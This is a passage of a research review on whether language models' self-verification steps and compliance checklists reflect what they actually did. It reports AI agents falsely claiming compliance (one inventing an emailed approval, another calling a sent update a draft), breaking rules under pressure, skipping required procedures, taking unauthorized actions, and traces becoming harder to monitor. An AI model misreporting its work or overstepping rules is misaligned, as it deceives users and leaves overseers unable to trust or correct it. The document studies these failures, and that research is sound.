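Li and colleagues then examined 1,704 confabulated steps in 314 cases and found that the model's answer never changed during any of them. They call this the key finding because, they argue, real verification would sometimes lead to a revision.

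But the rule for flagging steps almost guarantees this result. A step counts as confabulated only if it moves the probability of the answer by less than 0.02. The average probability at these steps was 0.85. An answer that starts there stays above 0.83, and no other answer can be more likely than one with over half of the probability. If a check had changed the answer, the probability would have moved much further and the step would have been excluded. The probability was also that of the correct answer, which the model already favored, so even a careful check would have confirmed it.

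Two other tests in the paper rely less on this definition. In the first, Li and colleagues cut the trace at a confabulated step and made the model answer. It was right 7.8 percentage points more often than when they cut the same trace at a random step, and 2.8 points more often than when they cut it one or two steps away. Some of this advantage also comes from how they chose the step, because they picked the confabulated step at which the correct answer was most probable. On the MATH problems, cutting at the confabulated step had no advantage over cutting at a nearby one.

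The other test, which is more convincing, kept the whole trace but replaced the text of a confabulated step with text from a different problem. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, while the same replacement elsewhere in the trace lowered it by about 2 points. The models apparently made little use of what the confabulated steps contained. The exception was one set of logic problems, where accuracy fell by 8.8 points. Even a 2-point drop is small, so most single steps in these traces were dispensable.

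Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used a better measure of commitment. They trained probes to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, from its internal activity partway through the trace. They also stopped the trace at various points and made the model answer, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether the text so far had reached an answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before a reader can, the model is more settled than its trace shows.

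The result depended on question difficulty. On general exam questions, which mostly require recall, the probe could often predict the answer of DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS-120B almost from the start, well before Gemini could find it in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started much closer to chance and improved as the trace went on. The paper's measure of mismatch is 0 when the text and the internal activity progress together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.42 on the exam questions and 0.01 on the science questions. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.44 and 0.23, so even on the science questions, some of its written reasoning did not reflect its internal progress toward an answer.

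Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in traces where the probe also found a large change in the model's internal answer, so they seem to be signs of real uncertainty. But Boppana and colleagues got inconsistent results on whether the change happened at the same step as the backtracking. The words "wait, that's wrong" may therefore show that a question was hard for the model, even if its internal answer changed at a different step.

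Young notes that other researchers use probes to look for information about an answer's correctness that the trace leaves out. As with probes for broken rules, finding this information wouldn't show that the model uses it.

### Why a real check usually changes nothing

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label the steps in reasoning traces from four open models on mathematics problems. Steps in which the model commented on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the trace, and were most common on the easiest problems. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of these steps rechecked an earlier result, and 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed it.

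This argument is persuasive as a complaint about wasted computing. Long and colleagues built a system that detects when a model starts a recheck, looks up how similar rechecks turned out, and prompts the model to move on if they rarely found anything. It shortened reasoning traces by up to 20% with about the same accuracy.

It is much weaker evidence that the checks are empty, because a genuine check of a correct result also changes nothing. In the earlier example of ten emails, the careful check passed 97.5% of the 400 rules, and ticking every box passed 100%. The careful check looks almost as empty as ticking every box, and emptier than the rechecks that Long and colleagues studied, if we judge by the share of checks that change nothing. It does better than ticking every box only on the eight broken rules.

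Long and colleagues' category of confirmations also includes both rechecks that approve a correct result and rechecks that approve a wrong one, because neither changes anything. To tell whether the 85% to 95% figure is reassuring or alarming, the researchers would have to count how many of the confirmed results were wrong.

Some evidence distinguishes checks made during reasoning from checks of a finished answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) cites earlier studies in which most checks of a finished answer restated it, whether or not it was right. Checks made during reasoning did better and were more frequent, at about 19 per trace compared with 6. When a model corrected an earlier step during its reasoning, the correction was more likely to be right than the original, and much more likely to contribute to a correct final answer. If this carries over to writing, a model that fixes a sentence while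 drafting the email may really be checking its work, even if its final pass through the 40 rules has no effect.

### Do checks work when there is an error to find?

A model's check can fail to fix an email because the model writes "Good" under every draft, or because it notes a forbidden word but leaves it in.

To test whether a model acts on its own check, Zhao and colleagues took cases in which the model had written a correct check and inserted errors into the earlier steps. The model sometimes ignored the check, followed the errors and gave a wrong answer. When the researchers added the signal for using a step, the model recovered the right answer in up to 51% of these cases. Some of those recoveries may not be due to that particular signal, because random signals restored between 21% and 77% of the right answers in the earlier test with misleading errors, depending on the model and the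 problems.

This experiment doesn't show whether the model would have caught the errors, because the check was already written when the researchers planted them. To test that, researchers have to give a model faulty reasoning and have it continue, writing its own check. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a set of problems for measuring how often models detect and correct errors in unfinished reasoning. A model trained to verify its own solutions did much better on these problems than the original model, and better than one trained only to solve problems. So training can reduce empty checking, and training a model to check reduces it more than training it to produce right answers.

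*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could find flaws planted in chains of reasoning about images. It also included clean chains to measure false alarms. The models had more trouble noticing a missing premise than a contradiction or an invented detail. If the same holds for emails, a forgotten disclaimer would be harder for them to notice than a forbidden phrase. But the models were checking reasoning they had been given, and had no answer of their own to revise.

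In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents that work through a computer's command line tried to verify their work more than 99% of the time once they had a complete solution. About 93% of the errors their checks reported were real. But many wrong solutions passed the checks, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. These agents could run programs to test their work, which a model usually doesn't do when it rereads an email it has written.

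Checking can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Li and colleagues added "Wait, let me verify each step" after a finished reasoning trace and had the model continue. This raised Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy from 28% to 78% on one set of logic problems but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 88% to 65% on another. Each set had only 40 problems, but the changes are too large for the added words to have had no effect.

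### Can an unfaithful trace still be informative?

A trace may leave things out and still tell a reader a lot about the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this by asking whether a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict its next one. They gave 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and asked for an explanation. Five other models then predicted what the first model would say about a slightly different patient, both with and without reading the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

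gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's explanations contain information about it that an outsider couldn't work out. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations.

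Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered into the men.

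These results are compatible with many checking steps having no effect on the answer. An explanation can accurately describe a model's tendencies even if no particular sentence in it influenced the answer. For example, if a model writes in its reasoning that the word limit is only a rough guide, the user learns something about how it is likely to treat the limit in the next email, whether or not the line "let me check the length" affected this one.

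METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has argued that traces can be highly informative despite being unfaithful. As Young describes, a trace can be useful for monitoring without mirroring everything the model computes, as long as its contents correlate with the behaviour that a monitor needs to catch. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives an example. After OpenAI's agents took unauthorized actions involving the company Hugging Face, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring traces would probably have caught those actions if it had been running.

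This argument is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. If a model has to count words in its trace to get the number right, and the trace contains no counting, it probably didn't check the length. So the absence of a check can be better evidence than its presence. But this inference is becoming less reliable. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its traces, and that the model can do many more tasks without a trace. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, but said its traces are still readable and informative.

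### How much of this applies to rule lists?

None of these experiments gave a model a long list of rules for a piece of writing. Most used problems with one short answer, because researchers can then measure the probability of that answer after each reasoning step. An email written under 40 rules has no single answer for a model to settle on in advance, so a check in its reasoning could change one sentence and leave the others alone.

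The contrast between easy and hard questions in *Reasoning Theater* suggests that written checks may affect the verdict more for some rules than for others. Counting the words in a draft takes many small steps, so the written count may well determine the verdict. Judging whether the tone is warm is closer to forming an immediate impression, so the model may reach its verdict before it writes a justification. No one seems to have tested whether rules differ in this way.

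*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured whether each step in a reasoning trace depended on the earlier steps that logically supported it or on other parts of the trace. More dependence on those other parts was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but only weakly or inconsistently with whether the answer was correct. By analogy, an email that follows all 40 rules is poor evidence that the checks in its trace had any effect.

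A direct test would plant a forbidden word in a draft inside the reasoning trace, let the model continue, and compare its verdict with its verdict on the clean draft. If the model flags the word, the researchers would delete the flag from the trace and let the model write the final email. If the word stays in the email only when the flag is deleted, the written check caused its removal. If the word is removed either way, the model would have fixed it without the written check.

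Repeating this for each of the 40 rules would show which checks affect the answer. Researchers can do this with open models, whose traces they can edit freely. It is much harder with models such as Claude, because Anthropic doesn't show users the raw trace.

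## When a model reports that it has checked every rule, is the report true?

When a model puts 40 ticks under an email, its report is true only if the email follows the rules and the model compared the email with each rule. Researchers can test the first condition by comparing the ticks with the email. They need a record of what the model did, such as a log of its tool calls, to test the second.

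### Reciting a rule while breaking it

The best evidence on the first claim comes from DriftBench, the test in which models broke rules they could still recite. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models 38 research briefs from 24 fields. Each brief has a research question, five to eight firm rules, such as a budget limit or a minimum sample size, and a few banned additions. The model proposes a study, and over the next four turns the user asks it to make the study more novel, strengthen the design, add one more component and tighten the causal story. In the sixth turn, the user asks for a final proposal.

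The system prompt tells the model to refuse any change that would break a rule and to end every answer with a checklist of the rules. A model that kept to the brief would therefore have been following its instructions, even if it turned down the user's latest request.

A model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the final proposals from 0 to 4, giving a 4 only if the proposal fully respected every rule. Under pressure, the share of proposals that scored below 4 ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 93% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, which was stricter, the range was 42% to 99%. With either judge, pressure lowered the average score by about a third of a point compared with a single answer.

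After each of the first five turns, Kruthof also asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, to reproduce the rules word for word. Every final reply that did not hit the output limit reproduced at least 80% of them. The brief was still in the context, so this tested copying more than memory, but it shows that the models still had access to the rules. Having the models review the brief after the second and fourth turns lowered the share of faulty proposals from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B and barely changed it for Llama.

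One brief excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 1,000 in its first proposal and in every later checklist, ending with "No counties with < 1000 residents: Yes". When asked separately for the rules after the fifth turn, it gave the right number. The "Yes" was correct for the limit the model had written, but the proposal broke the limit in the brief.

### Checklists that flagged nothing

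To see whether such ticks were typical, Kruthof compared the five commercial models' final checklists with a model judge's verdict on each rule. The comparison covers the conversations with pressure, whether or not they included the return to the brief. A rule counts as a "departure" if the judge found it stretched or broken.

| | Departures | Kept rules |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts | 282 | 4,376 |
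| Rule appears in the model's final checklist | 229 | 4,052 |
| Model's checklist flags the rule as unmet | 0 | 0 |

The models marked 223 of the 229 departures as compliant, 27 of them with some hedging, and gave no verdict on the other six. Almost all of the departures missing from the checklists came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers that hit the output limit. The models had been instructed to speak up about conflicts, but they openly renegotiated the rule in the final message in only two of the 282 cases.

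The hit rate and false-alarm rate are both zero, so the checklists had no discrimination. Like the imaginary check that marks every rule as met, they gave no information about which rules the models had broken. Someone who believed every tick would still have been right about 95% of the time, by the judge's standard, because the models kept most of the rules. The hedges might have helped a little if models hedged more on broken rules than on kept ones, but the study gives no figure for hedges on kept rules.

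### Were the departures real?

Most of the 282 departures from the rules were mild. The judge rated 268 "stretched" and 14 "broken". "Stretched" means that the proposal pushed a rule to its limit or handled it ambiguously, so ticking that rule can be defensible. Seven of the 14 broken rules appeared in the checklists, and the models flagged none of those either, but seven is a very small sample.

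The judge's verdicts are also open to doubt. When Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 50 of the departures without seeing the original verdicts, it agreed with 6, rejected 19 and could not decide on 25. Many of the undecided cases were claims that could not be checked from the final text, such as a budget marked as met with no breakdown of costs.

Human raters were stricter than the judge and often disagreed with it about which rules had been stretched or broken. In 78 proposals that both assessed, the raters marked 61 of 486 rules as stretched or broken and the judge marked 26. Only 13 rules were on both lists, so the raters disagreed with half of the judge's findings and marked 48 rules that it had not. The raters also disagreed among themselves. Over the same 55 proposals, one rater marked 31 rules as broken and another marked 86.

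The figure of 223 false ticks is therefore unreliable, and the true number could be much lower or higher. This only slightly weakens the finding about discrimination, though. The models flagged none of the 4,281 rules in their checklists, so relabeling those rules cannot produce a hit. The finding requires only that some rules were broken, and by the median label of three human raters, 15 of 41 proposals written under pressure broke at least one.

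The judge may have been lenient partly because it saw the ticked checklists. It read everything, while the raters saw the proposals without the closing checklist. In the case of the 10,000 residents, the judge noticed the wrong number in earlier turns but called the matter ambiguous, partly because the final checklist ended in "Yes". A second judge, which went through the rules one at a time, called it a clear error.

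### Promises and tool logs

A completed checklist is a claim about finished work, whereas *The Compliance Gap* (2026) mostly compares models' promises about how they will work with logs of what they then did. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files, which they could open one at a time or process with a batch tool. The paper's main result is that no model read any file individually in 60 sessions with the default wording. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to read the files individually in all ten of its sessions but used the batch tool each time.

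Only one of the experiment's four wordings explicitly banned batching, and the 0% result came from a different one. The paper opens with an auditor who tells an AI to open each file individually, with no scripts, which makes the 0% look more like disobedience than it was. The table shows the share of files that models read individually under the three non-default wordings.

| Model | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" |
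|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 62% |

When the prompt banned batching, four of the six models read at least 90% of the files one by one, probably because the prompt now named the shortcut and they followed it. What the default prompt asked for is less clear, because the paper summarises it as "check these files" but also describes the task as reading each file individually. If the models were told only to check the files, batching was a reasonable way to do that and broke no instruction. If they were also told to read each file individually, Claude Sonnet 4 did not do what it had promised.

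Some of the other results are odd. Mentioning a deadline took three models from 0% to 100%, though a deadline ought to encourage shortcuts. GPT-4o read about half of the files under a deadline and none when told not to batch. The prompts may have differed in more than the quoted phrases.

Two follow-up experiments suggest that the behaviour is a default that users can change. A single correction during the session fixed it in all 30 sessions tested. Removing the batch tools raised the share of files read individually to 75% on average, but the models then had few other ways to do the task.

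The paper's better evidence that models broke procedure comes from a task with no batch tool, in which they had to find and mask personal information before analysing a set of records. They skipped the masking in 96% of sessions. In another task, which required a written reason for each decision, models complied 97% of the time. According to the paper, training rewards written reasons and doesn't reward masking. That is plausible, but the paper includes no measurement of what training rewarded in any of these models. The rewards are inferred from the same pattern of compliance they are supposed to explain.

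All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages say little about the agents people use now.

### What the two theorems show

*The Compliance Gap* also presents two mathematical results. The first is meant to show that such gaps must arise, and the second is meant to show that no reader could detect them from text.

The first theorem considers training that rewards only the text a model writes, when the user also cares about what the model does. Take any model *m* that earns the highest possible reward *R*. The theorem holds that some other model *m′* earns the same reward and gives the user a greater benefit *U*:

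*R*(*m′*) = *R*(*m*) and *U*(*m′*) > *U*(*m*)

Suppose two models both write "I will read each file individually" and only one of them does it. The user is better off with that model, but both earn the same reward, so this kind of training doesn't favor either one. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce the worse model. Its claim also can't hold for every top-scoring model, because in this example no model serves the user better than the one that reads the files.

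Equal rewards alone would not produce a gap, so the argument also needs a reason for models to prefer the shortcut. The paper suggests that a batch call earns the same reward with less effort. That may be right, but the theorem does not include effort, so the claim that the gap is inevitable rests on the informal argument. The results also count against a strong reading of that claim, because Claude Sonnet 4 had the same training in every session and still read every file when the prompt told it not to batch.

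The second theorem uses the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. It says that no amount of processing can add information about a source to a signal that lacks it. Let *b* be what the model did and *y* the text it wrote. The theorem concerns the difference

*b* − E[*b* | *y*]

where E[*b* | *y*] is the best prediction of the behaviour from the text. No one who sees only the text can recover this difference. That is true almost by definition, because the difference is whatever the text fails to predict. The theorem doesn't say how large it is. If models that skip files tend to write vaguer summaries, a careful reader might be right 95% of the time, and the theorem would still hold. So it shows that a text can leave out facts about how the model produced it. It does not show that people and models will never be able to detect a broken procedure from text, which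 is the paper's stronger claim.

The paper's own test of readers fits the weaker conclusion. Nine people read pairs of sessions without the tool logs and sorted them into compliant, falsely compliant and partly compliant. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. Random guessing would have identified about five, so the raters must have shared some bias against calling a session compliant, which a lack of information doesn't explain. Six models given the same task were right 40% to 53% of the time on average and 60% at best, compared with 33% for guessing, so the text evidently contained some information about what had happened.

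For the 40-rule email, the limit applies only to the claim that the model did the checking. A reader can verify the tick beside "no exclamation marks" by looking for exclamation marks in the email. But to verify that the model compared the draft with all 40 rules, the reader needs the tool log or the reasoning trace, and a line in the trace may be a decorative step.

### Reports from agents that broke a rule

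In both of these studies, it is hard to be sure that the model did something wrong. *Unfinished-Bench* avoids this problem by using code to determine whether it did. It places agents in seven invented organisations, with staff directories, internal documents and working tools, and gives each agent a job that it can't finish without breaking a rule. For example, a payment might need two signatures but have only one, and everyone who could provide the second is away. The agent can stop and report that the job is incomplete, or it can use an emergency option to make the payment.

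The study ran 12 open models with and without pressure to finish. The pressure was an instruction to complete the task, plus up to six automatic prompts to continue when the agent stopped early. Pressure raised violations from 32% to 44% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 5% to 9% when the user had stated the rule.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 then classified the final reports from 178 of the violations. In each case, the model that broke the rule had kept it on the same task without the pressure. The table shows six of the models and the total for all 12.

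| Model | Violations judged | Falsely reported compliance | Described the act without calling it a violation | Disclosed the violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next | 20 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| All 12 models | 178 | 60 | 49 | 67 |

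One third of the reports were false, a little over a third disclosed the violation, often with a justification, and two omitted it. The differences between models are large, but the samples are small. A model that gave false reports a quarter of the time in such cases would still have about a 6% chance of producing ten honest ones in a row, so Qwen 3.8 27B's ten honest reports are encouraging but not conclusive. The six models that broke rules most often were also the least likely to disclose it.

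These agents admitted violations more often than the models in DriftBench, which admitted none in their checklists. The comparison is loose, because the study did not classify reports from runs in which the agent had kept the rule, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The violations, such as submitting a tax form without a required signature, were also much easier to recognize than a stretched research plan.

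In some cases the agent seems to have had everything it needed to report accurately. Muse Glimmer 30B had to file a regulatory return that lacked the finance chief's signature. It added a note falsely saying that he had approved the return by email, filed the return, and presented the approval as fact in its report. gpt-oss-120b sent a public status update to 6,412 email subscribers, then told the user that the update was still a draft awaiting sign-off.

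Not knowing the rule can explain at most 11 of the 60 false reports. In 80 of the 178 judged violations, the user had stated the rule in the instructions. In the other 98, the rule was in a document, and in 87 of those the agent wrote the rule down in its reasoning before acting. The agent might have missed the rule in the remaining 11. Even if all 11 led to false reports, the other 49 false reports came from agents that had received the rule from the user or had written it out.

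### Can models describe the rules they act on?

Relying on a model's self-audit report means assuming that the model's account of its rules is connected to how it behaves. Two 2026 studies tested that connection for rules learned in training, where the model has no list in its context to copy.

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their policy on each of 45 kinds of harmful request, then sent them such requests. OpenAI's o4-mini followed its stated policy 80% of the time, GPT-4.1 55%, DeepSeek-V3.1 29% and Llama 3.3 70B 25%. In the most common mismatch, a model stated that it would always refuse and then complied. Mittal left 13 of the 45 kinds of request out of o4-mini's score because its stated policy on them was too vague to test.

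The ranking is a weaker measure of self-knowledge than it seems. For the clearly harmful requests, only a refusal counted as a match, whatever kind of policy the model had stated, and every recorded mismatch came from those requests. A model could therefore raise its score by refusing more often, and o4-mini refused far more often than the others. The low scores are still informative, since a model that says it never helps with something and then often does has given a false account of itself.

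*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, the study of recipes described earlier, found the opposite mismatch, in which a model followed bans that it mostly couldn't list. Training taught a small Llama model to leave out five common ingredients, and the share of dishes in which it avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when asked which usual ingredients it would avoid, it named fewer than one in 20 of the banned ones, down from about one in ten before the training. Adding examples in which the model listed its banned ingredients did not help. The model could still predict fairly well what it would put in a given dish.

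In DriftBench, the models could list rules that they didn't follow, whereas the model here followed rules that it couldn't list. Good performance on one task is therefore weak evidence of good performance on the other. The second result comes from one small model and one narrow kind of rule, so it shows that a model can follow rules without being able to list them, but not how often this happens.

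### Why would a model tick a rule that it broke?

There are at least four possible explanations, and more than one could be true of the same model.

The model may be imitating finished checklists. People seldom publish a checklist with unmet items, so most checklists in the training text probably have every item ticked. On this view, the model ticks every item because checklists usually continue that way, whatever the draft contains. The misquoted rule about 10,000 residents fits this explanation well, since the model repeated the same line from one checklist to the next.

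Training may also have rewarded reassuring text. If the people or models who score answers prefer those that end by confidently ticking off the rules, a model will learn to write such endings. The DriftBench judge that treated an obvious error less harshly because of a "Yes" would have rewarded this habit if a developer had used it for training. This is the part of the argument in *The Compliance Gap* that does not depend on the theorem.

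The model may instead check its text and miss the violation. Models do miss many broken rules in their own text, and even people find it hard to agree on stretched rules. But a poor detector normally also flags some rules that were kept. The model judges in earlier tests made both kinds of mistake, whereas the DriftBench checklists flagged none of 4,052 kept rules. If the five different models were really checking, all of them would have had to require extremely strong evidence before flagging a rule. Missed violations probably explain some of the false ticks, but they are a poor explanation for the complete absence of flags.

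The remaining possibility is that the model detects the violation and reports compliance anyway. This means that information about the violation affects something else the model produces, such as its trace or its answer to a separate question, but not the report. This definition doesn't assume that models have intentions. The false reports in *Unfinished-Bench* are the best candidates. One agent, Gemma 4 12B, wrote in its reasoning that an emergency payment option was only for payments the bank had returned. It used the option for a different kind of payment, then reported that it had followed the documentation. But the agent may have concluded before it wrote the report that an exception applied. Writing down the rule shows that the agent had read it, but not that it still classified its action as a violation when it wrote the report.

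Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by altering a clean draft so that it breaks one rule. They would have the model write its checklist for both versions, then ask the same model in a separate conversation only whether the altered draft breaks that rule.

| Explanation | Does the model find the fault when asked separately? | What should make its checklist more accurate? |
|---|---|---|
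| It imitates finished checklists | Usually | A different format, such as a list of broken rules only |
| Training rewarded reassurance | Usually | Training that rewards correct reports, including admissions |
| It fails to detect the fault | Rarely | Better evidence, such as the result of a program check |
| It knowingly misreports | Usually, and the fault may appear in its trace | Removing whatever made an admission costly |

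If a model fails the separate question, it has a detection problem, and researchers need not look further. If it passes, the format is the easiest thing to vary next. Researchers could ask for the one rule that the draft comes closest to breaking, or show the model sample checklists with several crosses. If the model then puts crosses beside the planted faults and not beside the kept rules, imitation was a large part of the problem. If it places them at random, it has only learned to imitate a different kind of checklist.

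To tell whether false reports come from imitation or reward, researchers need an open model with versions saved before and after training on people's preferences. If the earlier version flags more of the planted faults, the later training taught the model to reassure, but if both versions mark every rule as passed, the habit predates that training. To test whether an agent knowingly misreports, researchers could vary what happens after it admits a violation. In one version of a task, the agent would expect an automatic message sending it back to work, and in the other, its report would end the job whatever it said. If an agent discloses the same violation only in the second version, it can detect and describe the violation, so inability doesn't explain its silence in the first.
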